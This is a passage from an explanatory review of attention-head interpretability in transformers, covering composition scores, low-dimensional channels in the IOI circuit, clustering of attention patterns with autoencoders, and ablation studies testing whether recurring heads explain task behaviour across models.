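| Value composition | $W_{OV}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | What the later head moves | Duplicate-token head 3.0 to S-inhibition head 7.9 |

Query and key composition both affect the later head's attention pattern. With value composition, the two heads act more like one "virtual" head that moves information in two steps.

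### The composition score

To measure how strongly two heads are linked, Elhage and colleagues took the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two matrices:

$$CS = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $W_2$ is the other matrix in the relevant product. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes, and it cannot exceed 1.

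The score worked well in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, where the only substantial link was key composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of the links, which a software bug had distorted. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the score through the training of another two-layer model. In the later stages, key-composition scores fell between the induction heads and first-layer heads outside the induction circuit.

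Singular value decomposition makes it easier to see what the score measures. It splits a matrix into components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction with a certain strength, its singular value. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, show that the squared score is a weighted average over all pairs of directions:

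$$CS^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the *i*-th direction that $W_2$ reads and the *j*-th direction that $W_1$ writes. The weights $p_i$ and $q_j$ are those directions' shares of their matrices' total squared strength. The squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages 1/*d*, so the score for random matrices is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 at width 768.

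The averaging can hide a link between heads that communicate through only a few directions. Suppose two heads, each with 64 equally strong directions, share exactly one direction and are otherwise randomly aligned. Sharing this direction raises the score only from 0.036 to 0.039. If we score just the shared component of the earlier head against the whole later head, we get 0.125.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

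In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 small known to be connected in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. So they split the matrices into their 64 components and scored each component separately. They label each component by adding a third number to the head's label, counting from zero in order of strength, so 7.9.6 is the seventh-strongest component of head 7.9.

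The links then became much clearer. Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6 when paired with name-mover 9.9. The highest of 64 normally distributed values is typically a little over two standard deviations above the average, so picking the best component is unlikely to explain the result. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which fed component 7.9.6.

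Heads 3.0, 7.9 and 9.9 form a chain. Head 3.0 writes its duplicate signal in two directions. Head 7.9 reads the signal through its value weights and writes mainly along one direction, which head 9.9 reads through its query weights.

Merullo and colleagues tested these channels by editing the weights and measuring how much more attention head 9.9 gave to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single S-inhibition head usually reduced this margin by 7–14%, although the deletion in head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each S-inhibition head reduced the margin from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the strongest component of each reduced it to 0.04. Evidently, the heads do not write most strongly through these channels, which is another reason the raw score fails to detect them.

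They then replaced a head's whole output with a vector along its channel and set the vector's size by hand. The test set had 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Scaling component 8.10.1 one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made head 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The channel therefore carries a position rather than a name. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. Adding or removing head 3.0's two-dimensional signal at either name also changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

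Changing attention doesn't always change the model's answer, so Merullo and colleagues also swapped the S-inhibition signals between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names but flipped the answer in only 35% of cases. A vector optimised directly for this purpose in earlier work scored somewhat higher on both measures (111.5% and 45.1%), while a baseline from the same work had almost no effect. The channels strongly influence which name the model chooses, but they usually don't determine it by themselves.

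The same channels also matter in the "Laundry List" task, where a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model must name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three S-inhibition components to values that direct head 9.9 to a chosen position in the list. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Because they chose the values according to the position of the correct answer, the improvement shows that the channels can steer head 9.9 around a list, but not that the model could have found the answer without help.

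A similar link exists in Pythia-160M, where S-inhibition head 6.6 feeds name-mover head 9.5 mainly through one component. This is better evidence of recurrence than similar attention patterns would be, because the heads match in both how they are connected and what effect they have.

### Why key composition looks different

The method found nothing for key composition. No component stood out in the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, even though this is the standard example of two heads working together.

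A likely reason is that the links have to carry different amounts of information. An S-inhibition head only has to indicate the first name or the second, so one direction is enough. A previous-token head has to indicate which of about 50,000 possible tokens came before, and that probably takes many directions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their measure, the projection kernel, ignores singular values and compares the whole 64-dimensional subspaces that two heads use:

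$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the two heads' subspaces share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 10. By this measure, the previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 have some of the strongest links to the keys of induction heads in GPT-2 small.

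Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how well each measure identifies the 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that belong to known classes. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. PK averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since a quarter of the heads have labels, a random ranking should get about 0.25, so the composition score was barely better than guessing. PK also did better in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). The two measures agree well over all pairs in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones researchers would investigate.

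Comparing a pair of heads with other pairs in the same model is more useful than comparing it with random subspaces. By Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula, two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have a mean PK of 5.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.11, so almost any pair of trained heads will differ from random by a statistically significant amount. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution with such tests because even the least informative type of pairing has a different spread from the random one.

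If the explanation is right, key composition should be low-dimensional when there is little to communicate. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found such a case in four model families in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They studied multiple-choice questions that models answer correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. In each model, a few middle-layer heads largely decide the answer by copying whichever option they attend to. Restoring only the original attention pattern of the main such head in Llama 3, head 17.24, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring the head's entire output.

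Sun and colleagues then looked for one query direction $u_q$ and one key direction $u_k$ that together reproduce the head's attention scores as closely as possible. With only these two directions, the score of token *j* becomes

$$(u_q^\top x_i)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^\top x_j)$$

Only the last factor differs between the options, so a single number per option determines which option gets the most attention. Increasing that number for an option made the models choose it more often. Heads a few layers earlier attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change the number. Intervention had the largest effect in the layers whose heads' main output directions aligned best with the key direction.

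Sun and colleagues fitted these directions to attention scores from prompts, so they did not find the channel from weights alone. They also tested only multiple-choice formats. Still, they showed that a later head's keys can depend on a single dimension.

### Every component as a lookup

Composition scores cover only attention heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes a single graph that also includes MLP blocks. An attention head sums values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. An MLP block can be written the same way, because each neuron has a key (its input weights), a value (its output weights) and an activation that sets how much of the value to add. Both are lookups of the form $\phi(S)\,U$, where $S$ contains the match scores, $\phi$ turns them into weights and $U$ contains the values.

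Chen and colleagues run the model once on a prompt and hold every $\phi(S)$ at the value it took. Each score is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so they can work backwards from the predicted token, dividing the credit at each step. At an attention head, they split the credit equally among the query, key and value branches, then divide each branch's share among the components that contributed to it. Unlike a composition score, the result applies only to that prompt.

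To check the links between components, researchers removed each component's output from the input to later attention layers, or to later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, link strength predicted the size of this effect well, with rank correlations within layers of 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLP blocks.

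On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the method also recovered the known links through the correct branches. The ranks below are medians, with 1 for the head that receives the most credit:

| Link | Branch | Found in | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name-mover | Query | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 96% | 2 | 5 |
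| Previous-token to induction | Key | 98% | 3 | 7 |

The percentages exclude layer 0. S-inhibition heads appeared only 48% of the time in the name-movers' key branch and had a median rank of 10 there, so the method distinguishes between branches.

Heads in layer 0 rank highly because they receive a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the IOI prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. Without the repeated name, head 3.0's share of the credit going into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.39% to 0.21%, as expected of a head that detects duplicates. The share of head 0.1, which is also labelled a "duplicate-token" head, rose from 10.82% to 14.65%. Two heads with the same label and links to the same later heads can therefore contribute in quite different ways.

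### What the linear picture leaves out

Holding the lookups fixed makes the graph linear, but it also means that a component's credit does not predict the effect of intervening on it. Removing a component that supplies half of a token's attention score might change nothing, because the token still has the highest score, or it might shift attention to another token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a large contribution need not be causally necessary. They could separate layer 0's constant contribution from the rest only by comparing matched prompts, and they had no suitable comparison for another task they tested, completing a range of years.

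Scores based on weights alone don't account for what happens between two heads. Heads 3.0 and 7.9, for example, are four layers apart, and the MLP blocks in between could erase or transform what 3.0 writes.

Composition scores also leave out normalisation. Before each layer reads the stream, GPT-2 rescales it according to the spread of all its values, so how strongly a later head receives a signal depends on everything else in the stream. Chen and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) modelled interference from the rest of the stream as noise in the lengths of query, key and value vectors. In models trained to do addition, changing the lengths by up to 10% made attention switch to a different token about 1% of the time. Treating the scaling as constant may therefore do little harm for heads that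 attend mostly to one token.

Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. These models have no single QK matrix, so Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query or key composition scores for them. PK avoids this problem because it compares the directions that the query and key weights respond to before any rotation. But many recent models share key and value weights among several heads, and PK cannot tell those heads apart by the shared weights.

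The composition score also depends on how the weights are represented. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that standard preprocessing changed the score substantially while leaving the model's output unchanged. A few residual dimensions with unusually large weights can also dominate the score. The score treats all input directions as equally likely, whereas real activations heavily favour some directions, so a high score can reflect directions that real inputs rarely use.

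Merullo and colleagues found a possible example when they searched the weights for new links to name-mover 9.9. The strongest came from 8.3.0, a component of head 8.3, which is outside the IOI circuit. Deleting the component changed 9.9's preference for the correct name by less than 0.01. On other text, head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible continuations. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that one can read, such as "book", but only about 5% to nouns that did not fit the verb. When they added a large multiple of the component's direction to the stream, however, 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had selected rose inconsistently, and only from 9% to 12% on average. Head 8.3 is connected to 9.9 in the same way as the S-inhibition heads, through one dominant component that feeds the query, but it appears to have a different function.

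## Attention patterns grouped by a trained model

Researchers can tell from the weights of two heads that one could feed the other, but they have to run the model and look at its attention patterns to see where either attends on real text. Large models have thousands of heads, each with a new pattern for every input, so researchers need an automatic way to sort them. They can define a template for a type of head in advance and score every head against it, or they can let an algorithm group similar patterns and then work out what the members of each group have in common.

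Templates detect only the types that somebody has already described. Clustering can find new ones, but a person still has to decide whether a cluster is a real type and what to call it.

### Scoring heads against a template

A template score is usually an average of attention weights. To score induction heads, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses Olsson and colleagues' repeated random sequence and averages each head's attention to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, with a cut-off of 0.3. The previous-token score is the share of attention that tokens give to the token just before them.

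*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports that these tests find 11 previous-token heads in layers 2–6 of GPT-2 small and 16 induction heads in layers 5–11, with no head in both groups. This order fits the mechanism, since induction heads need the output of previous-token heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same order in a model whose heads derive their keys and values from a shared compressed vector. Its previous-token heads are in layers 1–5, and all five of its induction heads are in layer 12.

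*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) scored 192 heads of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, against templates for attention patterns on 95 English sentences. The main templates were induction, attention to the previous token, and "text copying" (attention to other occurrences of the same word). A head qualified for a type if it scored more than 1.5 times the average of the 192, and 38 heads qualified for text copying. Head 26.28 scored 0.524, or 3.7 times the average, so the cut-off must be about 0.21. Some heads will pass a relative cut-off in almost any set, however weakly they copy. The score also measures only which tokens a head attends to, while Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to make the attended token a more likely output.

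Bektursun then attached a small trainable interface to these layers, taught the combination four non-language tasks, such as copying strings of bits, and zeroed one head at a time. Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one task, and four of them had passed the test for text copying. The probability that at least four of the five would have passed by chance is 0.006. Bektursun's main figure of 0.0013 is too low because it leaves out the fifth head, which failed the test.

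All 192 heads come from layers 24–29 of a 60-layer model, so the study does not show where each type occurs in the whole model. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) covers all 60 layers but sorts heads by the effect of ablating them on a visual matching task. The main heads for matching by object are in layers 30 and 31, and the strongest head for matching by relation is in layer 58.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) combined templates with clustering. They studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models that predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of a protein sequence. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations, and the models can use one copy to fill a gap in the other. They first narrowed ESM-3's 1,152 heads to the 149 that consistently mattered for this task. They gave each of these heads a set of hand-defined scores, including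 one for induction and one for attention at a fixed distance. They then grouped the heads by their scores using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups around their averages.

| Type | ESM-3 (48 layers) | ESM-C (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-position: attends at a fixed distance | 99 heads, layers 0–47 | 62 heads, layers 0–35 |
| Induction: attends to the matching place in the other copy | 7 heads, layers 23–42 | 12 heads, layers 12–35 |
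| Amino-acid-biased: attends to particular amino acids | 43 heads, layer 0 and layers 24–47 | 28 heads, layers 4–35 |

The induction cluster in ESM-3 is distinct, with an average induction score of 0.650 compared with less than 0.05 for the other two clusters. But induction was one of the scores used for the clustering, so finding an induction cluster is not very surprising. The choice of three clusters was also partly a judgement. For ESM-C, a standard measure of separation was slightly better for two clusters, but Pomerants and colleagues chose three because two would have merged the relative-position and amino-acid-biased heads. They acknowledge that hand-defined features may miss other behaviours.

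Any method that relies on attention patterns also needs suitable inputs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B without templates. The model's strongest induction head came third in one ranking, but it came 203rd in another that scored individual occurrences in ordinary web text, because it does little unless there is something to copy. Clustering attention patterns from ordinary text could easily miss such a head.

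### Clustering all the layers together

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, clustered all 384 heads of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, at once. They described each head by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 texts. These record how much attention tokens give to themselves, to punctuation and special markers, and to tokens at 16 ranges of distance. K-means produced four types:

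- Dense heads (26%) spread their attention widely and are mostly in the first layers.
- Diagonal heads (26%) attend mainly to nearby tokens and appear in almost every layer.
- Vertical heads (13%) attend mainly to punctuation and special markers and are mostly in later layers.
- Mixed dense and vertical heads (34%) are mostly in the middle layers.

All the heads were clustered together, so a diagonal head in layer 3 and one in layer 20 belong to the same type. Zeroing the diagonal heads cut question-answering accuracy from 83% to 5%, while zeroing the dense heads, which are about as numerous, cut it only to 80%. But the types are very broad, and averaging over 1,000 texts hides whether a head's pattern changes with the input.

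In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues collected the individual attention patterns of 144 heads on 1,000 images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. Similar patterns tend to get similar lists. The researchers explored a map of these lists and identified 13 patterns built from four basic shapes. Diagonal and horizontal lines often occur in early layers and hardly depend on the image, while vertical lines and blocks often occur in later layers and do depend on the image.

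However, an isolated cluster on the map usually contained one head's patterns for different images, rather than patterns from many heads. People identified the 13 types by comparing clusters by eye. Li and colleagues found a convincing case of repetition in which a head in layer 1 and another in layer 2 both make each patch of the image attend to the patch above it. Removing the first head changed its layer's output considerably but barely affected the final prediction. They attribute the small effect on the prediction to the second head performing a similar function.

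Clusters can also depend on the data. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) groups the heads of a vision transformer using two image collections. The last few layers differ from the rest in both. But with three clusters, the third contains heads from the last three layers for one collection and heads scattered throughout the network for the other.

One safeguard is to turn clusters into templates and look for them elsewhere, as Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* They took the 20 heads of Llama-3.1-70B chosen for their similarity to human brain recordings and clustered them on a task of completing patterns of symbols. One cluster favoured repeated symbols and another favoured the symbol that appeared only once. When they clustered 20 heads in each of 17 models without using these templates, a cluster favouring the symbol that appeared once emerged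 in all 17, and one favouring repeated symbols in 13. The result for all 17 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because 47% of all heads in these models match the template for the symbol that appears once, so almost any sample of 20 would contain several. Pinier and colleagues also caution that heads with similar profiles need not perform the same computation.

### How AP-MAE learns attention patterns

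An attention pattern is a grid of numbers, so researchers can treat it as an image. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) used image-recognition networks in this way to classify text that Pythia models had memorised. It first pooled the heads in each layer, so the networks could not compare one head with another.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) kept the heads separate. They trained an Attention Pattern Masked Autoencoder (AP-MAE) on each of three StarCoder2 code-completion models, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. StarCoder2's training data is public, so they could choose Java files that the models had not seen. Code's strict grammar also let them find thousands of similar completion tasks automatically.

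The training has four steps:

1. Hide a span of 3–10 tokens in a Java file, cut the input to 256 tokens, and have StarCoder2 fill the gap. Keep the attention patterns only if its answer is correct.
2. Take the natural logarithm of every attention weight in the 256 × 256 grid.
3. Divide the grid into patches of 32 × 32 and discard those above the diagonal, where a token would be attending to later tokens. This leaves 36 patches.
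4. Hide half the patches and train the autoencoder to reconstruct them from the rest.

Training each autoencoder on 72 million patterns took less than 100 GPU-hours. To fill in a missing patch, the autoencoder has to learn common features of the patterns, for example that a diagonal line usually continues. It summarises each pattern as an embedding, a list of 512 numbers.

The logarithm is essential because a few tokens, the attention sinks, receive most of the attention. Without it, these tokens dominated the training and the reconstructed patches were corrupted. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is as large as the step from 0.1 to 1, so faint lines become visible. The drawback is that two patterns can look clearly different to the autoencoder when the heads' outputs are nearly the same, because a head moves very little information along a connection with a weight of 0.001.

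Attention patterns have the same format in every model, so Katzy and colleagues could test each autoencoder on the other two models. The table gives the average reconstruction error, multiplied by 1,000:

| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

Using an autoencoder trained on a different model raises the error by 7–9% for the two smaller models, and by 22–40% if either model is the 15B one. Katzy and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal, which is fair for the two smaller models. All three models belong to the same family, so it is unclear whether an autoencoder would transfer to an unrelated model.

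### What the clusters contain

Katzy and colleagues next collected attention patterns for 11 tasks, using 10,000 inputs for each. In nine tasks, StarCoder2 had to supply a particular kind of code, such as a variable name, a number, an operator or the end of a line. Another task hid a random span, and the last replaced the code with random tokens.

This produced 211 million patterns for the largest model, too many to cluster together, so the researchers clustered each head's patterns separately. They first reduced each embedding from 512 numbers to 8 with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours close together. They then used HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance.

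Clustering within each head can show that a head produces the same few patterns on many inputs, but not that two layers share a pattern, because cluster numbers don't correspond across heads. The evidence for sharing comes from comparing examples side by side. A direct test would be to average the 512-number embeddings in each cluster and then cluster the averages from all heads together, which would take fairly little computation. Repeating this with a randomly initialised StarCoder2 would give a null model, since some patterns may arise from the architecture alone.

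The examples include vertical lines, where many tokens attend to the same one, and diagonal bands. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to an induction head, but its attention is strongest on the few tokens just before the current one. A very similar pattern also appeared when the input was random tokens, which seldom repeat and so give an induction head little to match. The pattern looks more like that of a head that attends at a fixed distance. A template test on a repeated sequence would distinguish the two, so templates remain useful for naming the patterns that clustering finds.

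The most interesting patterns are squares with strong diagonals inside them, whose size varies between heads. Katzy and colleagues knew of no earlier description of them, although Li and colleagues had found blocks in vision transformers. The squares did not appear with random tokens, so Katzy and colleagues suggest that they may indicate meaningful computation.

A simpler explanation is that the squares may just reflect the layout of the code, since Java files are full of nested blocks and similar lines, which random tokens lack. Shuffling the lines of a real file or trying other kinds of text could test this. Katzy and colleagues studied only Java, and only inputs of 256 tokens.

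Two similar square patterns also ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which represents each image as a whole rather than as a combination of smaller shapes. They suggest that a convolutional network, which can detect the same shape anywhere in an image, could find the squares directly. Clustering the heads separately may be another cause, because it prevents patterns from different heads from sharing a cluster.

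Larger models seem to have more varied patterns, but the trend is not steady. Most heads in the 3B model have only a few clusters. The 7B model has many heads with widely varied patterns, especially in later layers. The 15B model has fewer such heads than the 7B model. With only three models, it is hard to tell whether size is responsible.

### Predicting and correcting mistakes

If the clusters capture something important, they should help predict whether StarCoder2's answer is correct. Katzy and colleagues recorded the cluster of each head's pattern, which gave 720 labels per completion for the 3B model and 1,920 for the 15B model. For each task, they trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on these labels.

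Half the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50%. The classifiers reached 55–70%. They did best on the end of a line, at just over 70% for the 15B model, and scored only 55–60% on variable names, true-or-false values and text strings. The clusters therefore contain some information about correctness, but not much for many tasks. Katzy and colleagues did not compare the classifiers with the probability the model gave to its answer. The model already computes this probability, so the clusters would need to improve on it to be useful for catching errors.

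The researchers then used SHAP, a standard method, to estimate how much each head contributed to the classifier's decisions. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and these heads differed between tasks. Katzy and colleagues zeroed increasing numbers of them and tested the model on 1,000 completions it had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Zeroing a few heads increased the number of correct answers. The largest net gain was 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points, for the 15B model on line endings. For text strings, the largest was 112, for the 3B model. Zeroing more heads eventually made the model fail completely. On text strings, the 3B model failed after zeroing 200 of the heads most associated with correct answers, or 100 of those most associated with wrong ones. Zeroing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the heads the classifier picked out matter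 more to the model's answers than random ones do.

The gain is harder to interpret, partly because errors may be far less common in normal use than in the test set. Suppose zeroing some heads corrects 371 of the 1,000 wrong answers and spoils 100 of the 1,000 right ones, for the same net gain of 271. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, zeroing those heads would correct about 74 of 1,000 ordinary completions and spoil 80, a small net loss.

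Line endings are also a poor test, because the right answer is always to end the line. Any change that made the model end lines more often would raise its score, even if the model also ended lines in the wrong places. A better test would include positions where the line should continue.

Another odd result is that accuracy rose whether the researchers zeroed heads associated with wrong answers or heads associated with right ones. If the classifier could tell helpful heads from harmful ones, only zeroing the heads associated with wrong answers should help. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, that removing a few heads ends the competition, and that the model fails when the last working circuit breaks. They did not trace any of the circuits, and they say this needs more research.

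### Unusual patterns

An autoencoder trained only on normal patterns should reconstruct abnormal ones badly, so a large reconstruction error could indicate an abnormal pattern. Katzy and colleagues propose using AP-MAE this way but have not tried it. They trained it only on patterns from correct completions because they did not know whether mistakes involve anomalous patterns and worried that outliers would disrupt training.

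They already have the data for a first test, which would compare the reconstruction error on correct and incorrect completions. The difference may be modest, because the classifiers could barely separate the two groups on several tasks, and the autoencoder for the 7B model reconstructed patterns from the 3B model almost as well as its own. If a different model's patterns raise the error by only 5%, a single unusual head may be hard to notice.

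## Whether recurring components explain how a model does a task

Two studies from 2026 tested whether recurring components explain a model's behaviour. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, removed them and measured the damage. Li and Subramani used an algorithm to identify the components that matter for a task, then checked whether the same ones recur across examples and whether they matter specifically to that task. Both studies found that recurrence is a poor guide to function, although some of their controls are weaker than they appear.

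### Earlier evidence that tasks share components

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first made the case for reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They traced both tasks in GPT-2 Medium and kept the most important 2% of attention heads for each as its circuit. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them. The other four heads in the IOI circuit were three inhibition heads and a negative name-mover, while the other three in the Colored Objects circuit pass on which object the question is about.

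GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative name-mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and the name-movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as they do to the repeated name in IOI.

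The experiment shows that the inhibition heads influence the name-movers in the same way on both tasks, which is much better evidence of a shared function than the count of 25 heads. It does not show that GPT-2 Medium could have solved the task this way on its own, because the researchers had to supply the heads with the wrong answers.

Li and Subramani cite two later results of this kind. Lan and colleagues found a shared sub-circuit for related tasks in which the model continues a sequence, and Mondorf and colleagues found overlapping circuits for similar operations on strings of text. Li and Subramani note that none of this work rules out the possibility that every task needs the shared components.

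Components can also recur across models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the IOI circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed function. In the smallest model, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. But other heads took over, and the circuit's sequence of steps stayed much the same. The main exception was the smallest model's circuit, which had no duplicate-token heads.

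These results suggested that types of head might recur even where individual heads do not. But all the models came from one family, with the same training data and similar designs.

### Xu's method

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, set out a three-step method for finding heads that matter. The first step looks for heads whose output varies with the text. It collects a head's outputs over many inputs, computes their singular values $\sigma_i$, and calculates the participation ratio:

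$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the head always writes in the same direction and larger if it uses many directions. Each head's score is the sum of this ratio over training. In models with a billion parameters, the highest-scoring heads are mostly general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so this step cannot identify a circuit for a particular task.

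The second step therefore measures selectivity, which is the attention a head gives to a chosen target divided by what it would give if it attended evenly. In a sequence of 256 tokens with one target, a selectivity of 50 means the target gets about 20% of the head's attention. Xu requires a selectivity of at least 50 for induction heads and at least 100 for previous-token heads.

The third step removes the selected heads and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers, which is the usual control. It also removes every head in those layers to show how much damage is possible.

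Using this method, Xu found a group of three to six induction heads that mattered in each model tested. But the three largest models scored only 1–5% on the artificial induction test before any ablation, so ablation could lower their accuracy only slightly. Xu also trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random starting weights. All six versions learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads.

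The second study applied the method to four tasks:

- IOI.
- Greater-than. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should give a number above 32.
- Successor. The model continues an ordered sequence, such as days or months.
- Variable binding. After "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", the model should answer "Paris".

Xu tested three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary "dense" transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP block with 64 smaller ones and sends each token through only eight of them. Its design and training data otherwise resemble OLMo's.

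### One task, three models

On IOI, all three models ranked the correct name above the wrong one in at least 99.6% of prompts. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Xu replaced each group of heads with its average output. The figures in brackets are the mean and standard deviation for ten random groups from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
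|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Five S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The most important group of heads differs in each model. Pythia depends mainly on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name-movers. Knowing which group matters most in one of these models would therefore not identify the most important group in another.

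The models are more alike than this ranking suggests. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers performance by almost exactly the same amount in Pythia and OLMo. These heads rank second in Pythia only because removing the previous-token heads lowers its performance even more.

How important a component appears also depends on the measure used. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy unchanged but reduced the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads affect how strongly OLMoE prefers the right name but seldom decide its answer. The measure also helps explain why OLMoE's accuracy rose 26 points when its previous-token heads were removed. In nearly all its errors, some other word, such as a function word or punctuation, outranked both names, so the ablation must mostly have lowered the ranking of those words.

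In Pythia, the name-movers seemed not to matter when Xu removed them alone, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy to 37.6% and made the model slightly prefer the wrong name. Xu interprets this as a redundant late pathway alongside the early previous-token one. But accuracy fell to about 8% when the previous-token heads were removed, and a true backup would have preserved most of it, so the late heads and the previous-token heads look more like successive stages of one process.

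These results seem to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found functioning name-movers in Pythia models both smaller and larger than this one. The difference may come partly from how Xu labels heads. Xu counts a head as an S-inhibition head if it attends from the end of the sentence mainly to the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, such heads redirect the name-movers. But Tigges and colleagues also found "copy-suppression" heads in Pythia, which attend to a repeated name and directly lower its logit, so attention patterns alone cannot distinguish the two kinds. They treated name-movers and copy-suppression heads as the circuit's last step, and the two groups together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. That fits the large effect of Xu's combined ablation.

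### Five possible outcomes

Xu sorts the results of such tests into five categories:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect for that model and task, at least three times the random effect | OLMoE's name-movers on IOI |
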